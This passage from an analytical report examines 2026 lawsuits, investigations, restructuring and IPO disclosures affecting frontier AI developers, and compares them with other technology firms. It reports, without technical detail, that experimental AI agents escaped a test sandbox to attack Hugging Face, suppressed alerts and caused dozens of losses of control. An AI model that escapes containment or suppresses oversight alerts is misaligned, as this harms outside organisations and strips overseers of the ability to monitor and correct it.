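A court order could matter more than the money, because requiring OpenAI to prove that a sandbox was secure before each test would affect how it develops every new model. By early December, the court had not ruled on any of these requests.

OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says that since the incident it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests. These disclosures help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they are a weak answer to the deception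 claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

OpenAI's better defence to the nuisance claim may be that the harm was limited. A public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face is one company. The state can point to the other incidents and to the many programs that depend on shared code, but it also relies heavily on attacks that have not happened yet.

### The nonprofits' suit to halt development

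Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits, which are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked for much more than California did.

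They also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that building models nobody can reliably control creates a nuisance, because it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property, including computers, and that creating such a nuisance is an unlawful business practice.

They quote the defendants' leaders to show the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". A company usually cannot exclude its own executive's statement as hearsay. But Amodei's estimate concerns AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's next model would be unlawful to build, and even weaker evidence about Google's.

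The nonprofits must overcome several obstacles before a judge would consider a halt. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' group had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

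Proving the nuisance would be harder, because the groups have to connect each defendant to a harm, and the documented incidents are much less serious than the extinction they fear. A judge could also decide that halting an industry is a question for lawmakers. A court-ordered halt would leave developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, free to continue.

The judge would also have to define "new model", because developers update their products constantly and an order too vague to follow is unlikely to survive an appeal. A narrower request, such as an independent check of each sandbox before a dangerous test, would be easier to win and enforce, but it would not achieve what these plaintiffs want. The court had not ruled by early December, and no defendant is known to have changed its plans because of the suit.

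### Did legal pressure cause the safety changes of 2026?

OpenAI changed its safety practices several times in 2026, often within weeks of a lawsuit or investigation.

| Change at OpenAI | Date | The company's explanation | Nearest legal pressure | Evidence that it was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May | Showing how its practices fit new laws | SB 53, in force since January | Ordered change, to the extent SB 53 requires it |
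| Two-week pause in some training | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and signs that a new model might be dangerous | Florida's suit of 1 June | Weak inference |
| Pause in training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | California's investigation, announced in September | Weak inference |
| Access for four outside evaluators | Announced 16 November | Independent assessment | California's suit, filed the same day | Weak inference |

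The framework OpenAI published in May has the clearest link to the law. OpenAI (2026) said it explained how the company's practices fitted SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. But the older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of OpenAI's safety work, so the new document probably changed the company's paperwork more than its testing. The new framework also applies only in some cases to models used solely inside the company, and the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models of that kind.

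#### The August pause

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. This explanation is more likely than a response to state legal pressure, because California had not yet announced its investigation and Florida's suit was about ChatGPT's effect on users.

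The law may still have played a part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of a Critical model since April 2025. SB 53 made this requirement legally binding, so continuing without the safeguards would have risked a penalty. However, OpenAI made the rule before the law existed and did not mention SB 53 as a reason, and a possible $1 million fine was trivial next to the cost of delaying a flagship model.

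The pause lasted longer than two weeks for OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. eWeek reports that the extra monitoring raised the computing power needed for development by about 20%, which may be the most expensive of these changes.

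#### The September pause and Florida's motion

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida filed a motion on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models. OpenAI's second pause had begun eight days earlier, so the motion could not have caused it. The motion also asked the judge to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

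California's investigation is a slightly more likely cause of the pause, because OpenAI knew that another escape would look much worse while the state was examining the last one. But the pause followed a specific technical failure, and OpenAI resumed on 1 October, while the investigation and Florida's motion were still active. If legal pressure had been the main cause, OpenAI would probably have waited longer.

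#### Outside evaluators

*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on the day California sued the company. The evaluators can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

No company negotiates four such agreements in a day, so the lawsuit did not produce them, though OpenAI may have expected it and timed the announcement accordingly. Anthropic's example suggests a wider cause, since California had not sued Anthropic, yet the company had announced a month earlier that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees'. Both companies had also promised independent audits in the White House's Joint Commitment in late September.

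The incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's safety changes better than the lawsuits do. Legal pressure probably made it riskier to do nothing after an incident, but that effect is hard to observe, and no frontier developer has said that a lawsuit made it pause training.

### Does liability punish candour?

California's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own research and disclosures as evidence. OpenAI published research on how hard its models are to supervise, disclosed that agents had suppressed alerts, and told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. A developer's lawyers could draw the unwelcome lesson that studying the problem less, or keeping the findings private, would give a plaintiff less to quote.

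Enforceable policies could also lead companies to promise less, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a loose one. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of wider regulation, not SB 53, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change.

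Admitting a danger can hurt or help a company in court, depending on the claim. It helps the state prove nuisance by showing that the company knew of the danger, but it also helps the company defend against a deception claim, because customers who have read an honest warning are harder to mislead. Much of California's case is about reassuring statements that the state says were false, and OpenAI could have avoided that part of the case by being more candid earlier.

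Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making silence risky too. If every developer had to report every escape from a sandbox, the developer that disclosed the most would no longer stand out. SB 53 does not go that far because it defines an incident narrowly. It also penalizes false statements, but such penalties work only alongside a duty to report, since a company that publishes nothing has made no false statement.

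Honest mistakes need protection as well. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it keeps incident reports out of public records requests. But neither protection stops the state from using the same facts under its Unfair Competition Law. Aviation has a stronger model. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

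A similar rule for AI could bar the state from using a report that a company files promptly to prove fault, while still letting it prove the same facts from logs and testimony. The rule should not protect a company that had already told the public the problem did not exist. The state would lose some evidence, but it could learn of failures much sooner than it learned of OpenAI's.

### How to write a commitment

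A useful commitment is specific, achievable and checkable. Many published commitments fail at least one of these tests. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, for example, was specific, but outsiders could not check it.

The central promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague. For a model with Critical capabilities, the company requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" during development. Two careful people could disagree about whether a set of safeguards meets that standard. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the group's advice. A promise this vague is hard to enforce, and it also does little to help the company prove that it acted responsibly.

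For the risk that caused the Hugging Face attack, a sounder commitment might read:

> Before we test a model with High or Critical hacking ability, staff who did not build the sandbox will spend at least 40 hours trying to reach the internet from inside it. If they succeed, we will not start the test until we have closed the route and repeated the check. Every six months we will publish how many checks we ran, how many found a route out, and any tests we started without a check.

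This commitment specifies who does what, when, and what happens if the check fails. An outside evaluator could compare the published numbers with the company's records. The company promises only a procedure, which it controls, because nobody can guarantee that no model will ever escape. The number of hours is only an illustration, and a developer should base the actual number on how long such attacks take to succeed.

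Before publishing a commitment like this, a developer should:

1. Ask the engineers who would carry it out whether they already do it, and try it on a recent model. If they cannot do it yet, the company should describe it as a plan with a date.
2. Define every term that decides whether the rule applies. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a model needed one dangerous ability or two.
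3. Name the person who can approve an exception, and require written reasons.
4. Keep the evidence that each step happened.
5. Compare the commitment with the company's marketing, blog posts and testimony. A careful framework is little help if an executive has told customers that the models cannot escape.

The company should then review the text whenever its practice changes. If it finds that it has broken a commitment, quickly correcting the public statement will not undo the violation, but it will limit how many people the old statement can mislead. That could greatly reduce the penalty under a law that counts each violation separately.

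## Raising capital and restructuring under legal challenge

OpenAI made some of its most enforceable safety commitments because it needed money. Its investors wanted a new corporate structure, and two state attorneys general could go to court to block the change.

### How legal risk affects funding

Investors can make their funding conditional on a legal outcome. Those who invested $6.6 billion in OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. An official who could delay the restructuring past that deadline could therefore reduce the investment by as much as $20 billion.

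Insurance covers less of the risk than in most industries. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Insurers rely on their customers not all suffering losses at once, but one flawed model can harm thousands of people in the same week. Several insurers have asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

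A lawsuit can affect a company's accounts before the case ends. Under US accounting rules, a company must record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts. A company selling shares to the public must also publish a prospectus that sets out its main risks. Investors can sue over a serious misstatement or omission in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

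### How OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The nonprofit would have held shares in the new company but lost control of it.

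Attorneys general supervise charities and can sue one that abandons its purpose or sells its assets too cheaply. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She hired a financial adviser to study the deal and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

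In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Because both accounts link the reversal to the attorneys general, that explanation is well supported.

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it.

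| | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the for-profit company | The nonprofit would give it up | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors |
| Safety decisions | Directors would balance the mission against investors' interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Safety committee | No published guarantee of its powers | Stays with the nonprofit and can stop a release |
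| State oversight | No special arrangement | Regular meetings, and notice of major changes |
| Investors' returns | Ordinary shares, without a cap | Ordinary shares, without a cap |

The attorneys general changed who controls OpenAI more than how investors profit from it. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%.

#### The safety conditions

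The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety or security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings.

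OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

Some of these conditions only preserve what OpenAI already had. The committee's powers come from a board resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum describes the committee's right to approve safety decisions as "consistent with current practice". A promise to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers is too vague to require anything new. The state gets 21 days' notice of a change but no veto, so it would still have to persuade a judge to block the change. The memorandum also does not specify who decides whether a question is about safety.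 A launch date, for example, could be a safety question or a commercial one.

Critics disagree about how much the states gained. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, saw the mission-only rule and the committee's powers as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the groups that later sued to halt frontier development, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The nonprofit and company boards also had nearly the same members. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, do not serve on the company's board.

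The committee's power to stop releases also would not have contained the agents responsible for the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because they were still in testing. It can also oversee how OpenAI develops models, but to prevent such an attack it would have to identify a weakness in the sandbox before the agents found it.

Even so, the conditions on OpenAI are harder to undo than a voluntary structure, because its leaders would have to deal with two states first. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a voluntary structure in which a trust of people with no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the founders' share of the vote on most other shareholder matters at 50.1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

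### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued it in California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then used it to build a business for themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025 and offered an early trial instead. OpenAI therefore completed the restructuring six months before the trial began, with some risk that a court would later undo it.

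Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in "ill-gotten gains", according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), while The Decoder (2026) puts the claim at $134 billion. Even the lower figure was about 16% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, although Microsoft would have paid part of it.

#### What the documents showed

The evidence embarrassed both sides. Brockman worried in his private journal in 2017 that it would be a lie to say he was committed to the nonprofit if OpenAI became a for-profit company a few months later. But emails that OpenAI published show that Musk also considered a for-profit company that year and wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. A third founder, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a long memo he wrote for OpenAI's board in 2023 that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

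These documents show that the founders discussed making money earlier than their public statements suggested. They do not settle whether Musk's donations came with legally binding conditions. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations had no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

#### The verdict and its effects

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline passed was a question of fact, Fortune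 (2026) reported. There was no public record of an appeal ruling by early December.

The lawsuit did not result in a court order changing OpenAI's structure. It may have added to the pressure behind the May 2025 reversal, but OpenAI credited the attorneys general, who could have blocked a deal that the company had to finish by December. The lawsuit's clearest effect was to make OpenAI hand over private records, some of which later reached the newspapers suing it over copyright. The verdict also removed a large uncertainty for investors. Within about three weeks, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, though it had probably been preparing for months.

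### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length alone proves little, because companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

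A risk factor is a warning about what could happen, usually with no probability given. The threat of lawsuits over omissions encourages companies to include even remote dangers. A warning that regulators might treat Anthropic unfairly is therefore not evidence that they have. Statements about past events are much stronger evidence, because the company could be liable if they are false.

| Subject | What had already happened | What Anthropic warned could happen |
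|---|---|---|
| Investigations | The FTC demanded information in October 2026 | Antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom |
| Injury claims | Courts had not settled whether AI is a product or a service | Lawsuits over its models' outputs, its agents or customers' use of them |
| Politics | Influential politicians had criticised the company | Selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas |
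| Export controls | The government had restricted two models in June | The restrictions could return |
| Training | It had delayed training its next base model for over a month to improve security | Similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors |

The most important new legal fact is the FTC's demand to Anthropic, which covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Like a subpoena, the demand is not an accusation. The training delay is less relevant to legal pressure, because Anthropic attributed it to the risk of model theft.

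Anthropic told investors that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to AI training, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). This is accurate, but Anthropic also takes this position in court, and conceding more in the prospectus would help the music publishers suing it.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it could face political backlash, including enforcement that similar rivals might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still expects to continue its political advocacy, and it acknowledged that the rules it supports could slow its growth.

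Companies that disclose more may face more legal pressure. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to impose more scrutiny on it than on less transparent competitors. Anthropic claims this has already happened, but the quoted passage gives no example.

Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst harm AI might cause. This warning is about a catastrophe, not ordinary lawsuits. If it is right, shareholders would bear the loss until the company ran out of money, and the victims or the public would bear the rest.

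Despite the legal risks, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% that day. This shows that investors thought the likely profits outweighed the legal risks, not that those risks are small.

OpenAI's filing cannot provide a comparison yet, because the version it submitted in June was confidential (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). SpaceX's public prospectus records a cloud agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists among Anthropic's purchases of computing power.

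### How large are the legal costs?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The funding round Anthropic announced in September 2025 | $13 billion | 11.5% |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 8.8% |
| Money on hand, according to the prospectus | $131 billion | 1.1% |
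| Spending commitments | $895 billion | 0.17% |

When Anthropic agreed to the settlement in August 2025, its annual revenue rate was just over $5 billion, so the settlement equalled more than three months of sales. A year later it equalled about eight days of sales. The commitments are a weak measure of what Anthropic can afford because they are future bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

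Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A second settlement as large as the first would have almost quadrupled that loss.

Going public may also have brought forward part of what Anthropic owes. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a report by the authors' lawyers, says a $450 million payment is due by September 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner. If the November offering counts as such an event, the payment will be due around the end of 2026.

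#### Why delay can cost more than a fine

A fine has a limit, so a company with enough cash can pay it and keep operating, but an injunction or exclusion stops the income that funds everything else. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $185 million in revenue for each day it could not sell anything.

The company would still have to pay for computing power during a halt. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, force early repayment of debts and cut off access to infrastructure. A long interruption could therefore do far more damage than the lost sales alone, and the company's large commitments, which make a settlement look small, increase that risk.

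SpaceX faces a similar imbalance over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, where the maximum penalty for a year-long violation is about $45 million. The cloud agreement in its prospectus is worth about $41 million a day. If the agreement depends on power from those turbines, a two-day shutdown could cost more than the penalty.

The June 2026 export directive showed investors the risk of government intervention. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on frontier AI companies should have expected the government to intervene. He also thought the directive would have a "chilling effect" on research, because OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

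Some penalties rise with a company's revenue. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act could reach about $2 billion for Anthropic if it kept selling at its third-quarter rate for a year. That would be a serious cost, but only about 11 days of revenue.

#### A smaller developer's calculation

For a small company, the cost of defending itself can matter more than the penalty. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and spends $1.5 million a month, which gives it about 13 months to find new funding. Legal bills of $300,000 a month would reduce that to 11 months, and the lawsuit might also deter new investors. Even at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, a copyright claim over 30,000 works would come to $22.5 million, more than the start-up has.

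A small developer also has less bargaining power. It may have only one product, so an injunction that a large company would survive could put it out of business. It is less likely to get a meeting with federal officials, and it may have to accept whatever exclusions an insurer proposes.

Very large penalties can deter a small company less than a large one. Owners usually lose only what they invested, so once a possible penalty exceeds the company's assets, raising it further doesn't increase their loss. A regulator may therefore influence a small developer more through inspections or conditions on a release than by raising the maximum fine.

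### Political spending

Developers and their investors also spend money to change the laws. These are some of the largest sums reported early in the 2026 election campaign:

| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | Opposing a patchwork of state AI laws |
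| Meta | $65 million planned for state elections | Supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action | Supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Federal lobbying costs much less. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on it in 2025, and Meta about $26 million.

Leading the Future has the clearest connection to legal pressure, because its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so linking the donation to the company's legal problems is an inference. Anthropic's donation is harder to explain as self-defence, because it supports rules that would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic said that groups opposing such rules were already receiving large sums, which suggests it was responding mainly to its rivals' spending.

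The donors are probably more worried about stricter laws that could delay a model or forbid its release than about the fines in California's safety law. The $125 million raised is far more than a few of those $1 million fines would cost.

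## What happened at other technology firms under similar pressure

Frontier AI developers have faced serious legal pressure for only about three years, too short a time to show which changes will last. Other technology firms have faced it for much longer. The best comparisons are with firms that faced the same type of pressure, because a regulator that can suspend a service affects a company differently from a court that can only fine it.

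| Pressure | Firm | What changed | How long it lasted | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust judgment | Microsoft | PC makers could promote rival software | Eight and a half years of supervision | Google's search judgment, which covers its chatbot |
| Consent order | Facebook | Privacy review of every new product | Since 2020, due to end in 2040 | OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California |
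| Suits by most states | Meta | Time limits and night blocks for teenagers | Mostly ten years from 2026 | State suits against OpenAI |
| Suspended permit | Cruise | Driverless rides stopped | Permanent | Export controls on two Anthropic models |
| Copyright injunction | Napster | The service closed | Permanent | None |
| Copyright suit | YouTube | Automated matching of uploads | Since 2007 | Anthropic's filters for song lyrics |
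| Export ban | Huawei | Its own chips and phone software | Since 2019 | Chip controls on Chinese developers |
| Forced sale | TikTok | New majority owners in the US | Since January 2026 | None |

### Antitrust: Microsoft and Google

The US Justice Department and about 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly against rival web browsers. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court threw out that order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, and the Justice Department settled the case in return for rules on Microsoft's conduct. Microsoft had to let PC makers install and promote rival software, and to license the protocols that other companies' servers needed to work with Windows. A Technical Committee of three outside experts checked that it complied.

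The judgment took effect in November 2002 and was meant to last five years. Microsoft took so long to document the protocols properly that the judge extended the judgment until May 2011. By then Internet Explorer had lost much of its market to Firefox and Google's Chrome. The judgment may have helped these rivals, but many users also thought they were better browsers. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted Microsoft while Google was building Android, and that otherwise people would be using Windows phones. As Microsoft's founder, Gates had reason to blame the case for the company's failure in smartphones, so his account is weak evidence of the case's effect.

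Google's search case has also been slow. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome. He also declined to ban the payments because, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains, a ban would harm the companies that receive them. Google must instead share some search data with qualified competitors, supply them with search results and advertisements, and limit its contracts for preloading apps to one year. A new Technical Committee helps enforce these requirements.

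ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google. By 2025 Mehta regarded chatbots as a serious threat to search engines, and he extended the remedies to chatbots so that Google could not dominate that market too. The one-year limit covers Google's Gemini app. OpenAI could benefit from the shared data, since Mehta named it among the companies that should easily keep their status as competitors.

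Google appealed in January 2026. Mulholland (2026) argued for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to. Google asked Mehta to pause the data sharing but accepted the contract limit in the meantime, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet show what harm it would do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). On 29 May he decided how much Google could see of the confidential information that its competitors give the Technical Committee. By autumn Google was complaining that the government wanted measures beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

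The government thinks the remedies are too weak. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that it appealed in February, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the government in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v Google amicus brief*, which objects that Google can keep paying to be the default search engine. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* is more hopeful but warns that the committee needs enough staff, because Google used its discretion to undermine similar remedies in Europe.

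No technology company looks likely to be broken up in the near future. US agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to force a break-up, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the latest case, a Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but did not require the company to sell it, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

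The search case changed Google's record-keeping before it changed its business. For years the company's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, even if Google had told that employee to preserve evidence. Google changed the setting for those employees in February 2023, when the Justice Department and other opponents were seeking sanctions. Mehta criticised the old practice in his 2024 ruling but imposed no penalty. In a separate case by the games company Epic, a judge let the jury presume that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, and Epic won.

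An AI developer could replace the disputed product several times before an antitrust remedy arrived. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than two years after launching it, while Google's search case took almost five years to reach a remedy.

### Supervision: Facebook's $5 billion order

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook, now Meta, would pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The fine was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The company also accepted 20 years of supervision, which a court approved in April 2020. It must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product, pay for regular outside assessments, and keep a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and could face penalties for a false certification.

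These agreed changes created a large bureaucracy. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which exceeds the fine. But that figure doesn't show how well the programme protects privacy. In May 2023 the FTC said the outside assessor had found serious gaps in the programme. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about who could contact their children through Messenger Kids. Meta disputed the accusations.

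The reviews may also be getting less thorough. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have AI handle up to 90% of its risk assessments, including privacy reviews. Meta said people would still judge new and complicated issues. A company can therefore keep a required review but have people do less of it.

OpenAI's memorandum with California gives the state regular meetings, but no outside assessor has to report on the company's safety work. Assessing an AI model would also be harder than checking who can see a user's photographs, because the assessor would have to predict how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested.

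### Mass suits: Meta's settlement over teenagers

A group of states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by minors and had misled the public about the risks. Their evidence came largely from internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over in discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy group. A trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

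Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts its settlement payment at about $18 billion over ten years, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. By Meta's figures, about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, which averages $1.27 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

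The product changes apply to users under 18:

| Subject | Terms now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of Facebook and Instagram together | Two hours, unless a parent allows more | One hour |
| Night-time use | Blocked from midnight to 6 am by default | Blocked from 10 pm to 7 am |
| School-day notifications | Off from 8 am to 3 pm by default | No change announced |
| Recommended posts | Teenagers can choose a feed without personal recommendations | No change announced |

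Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Some other terms only require Meta to keep existing protections, such as private accounts for teenagers on Instagram. Meta had introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, 11 months after the states sued, which suggests the lawsuit was already affecting its products.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Infinite scroll remains, letting users keep reading without reaching the end of a page.

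#### What depends on YouTube and TikTok

Meta will pay the states the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's remaining payment depends on each rival. If both agreed, the states would gain nearly $16 billion from the three companies. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general* notes that neither rival was a party to the case.

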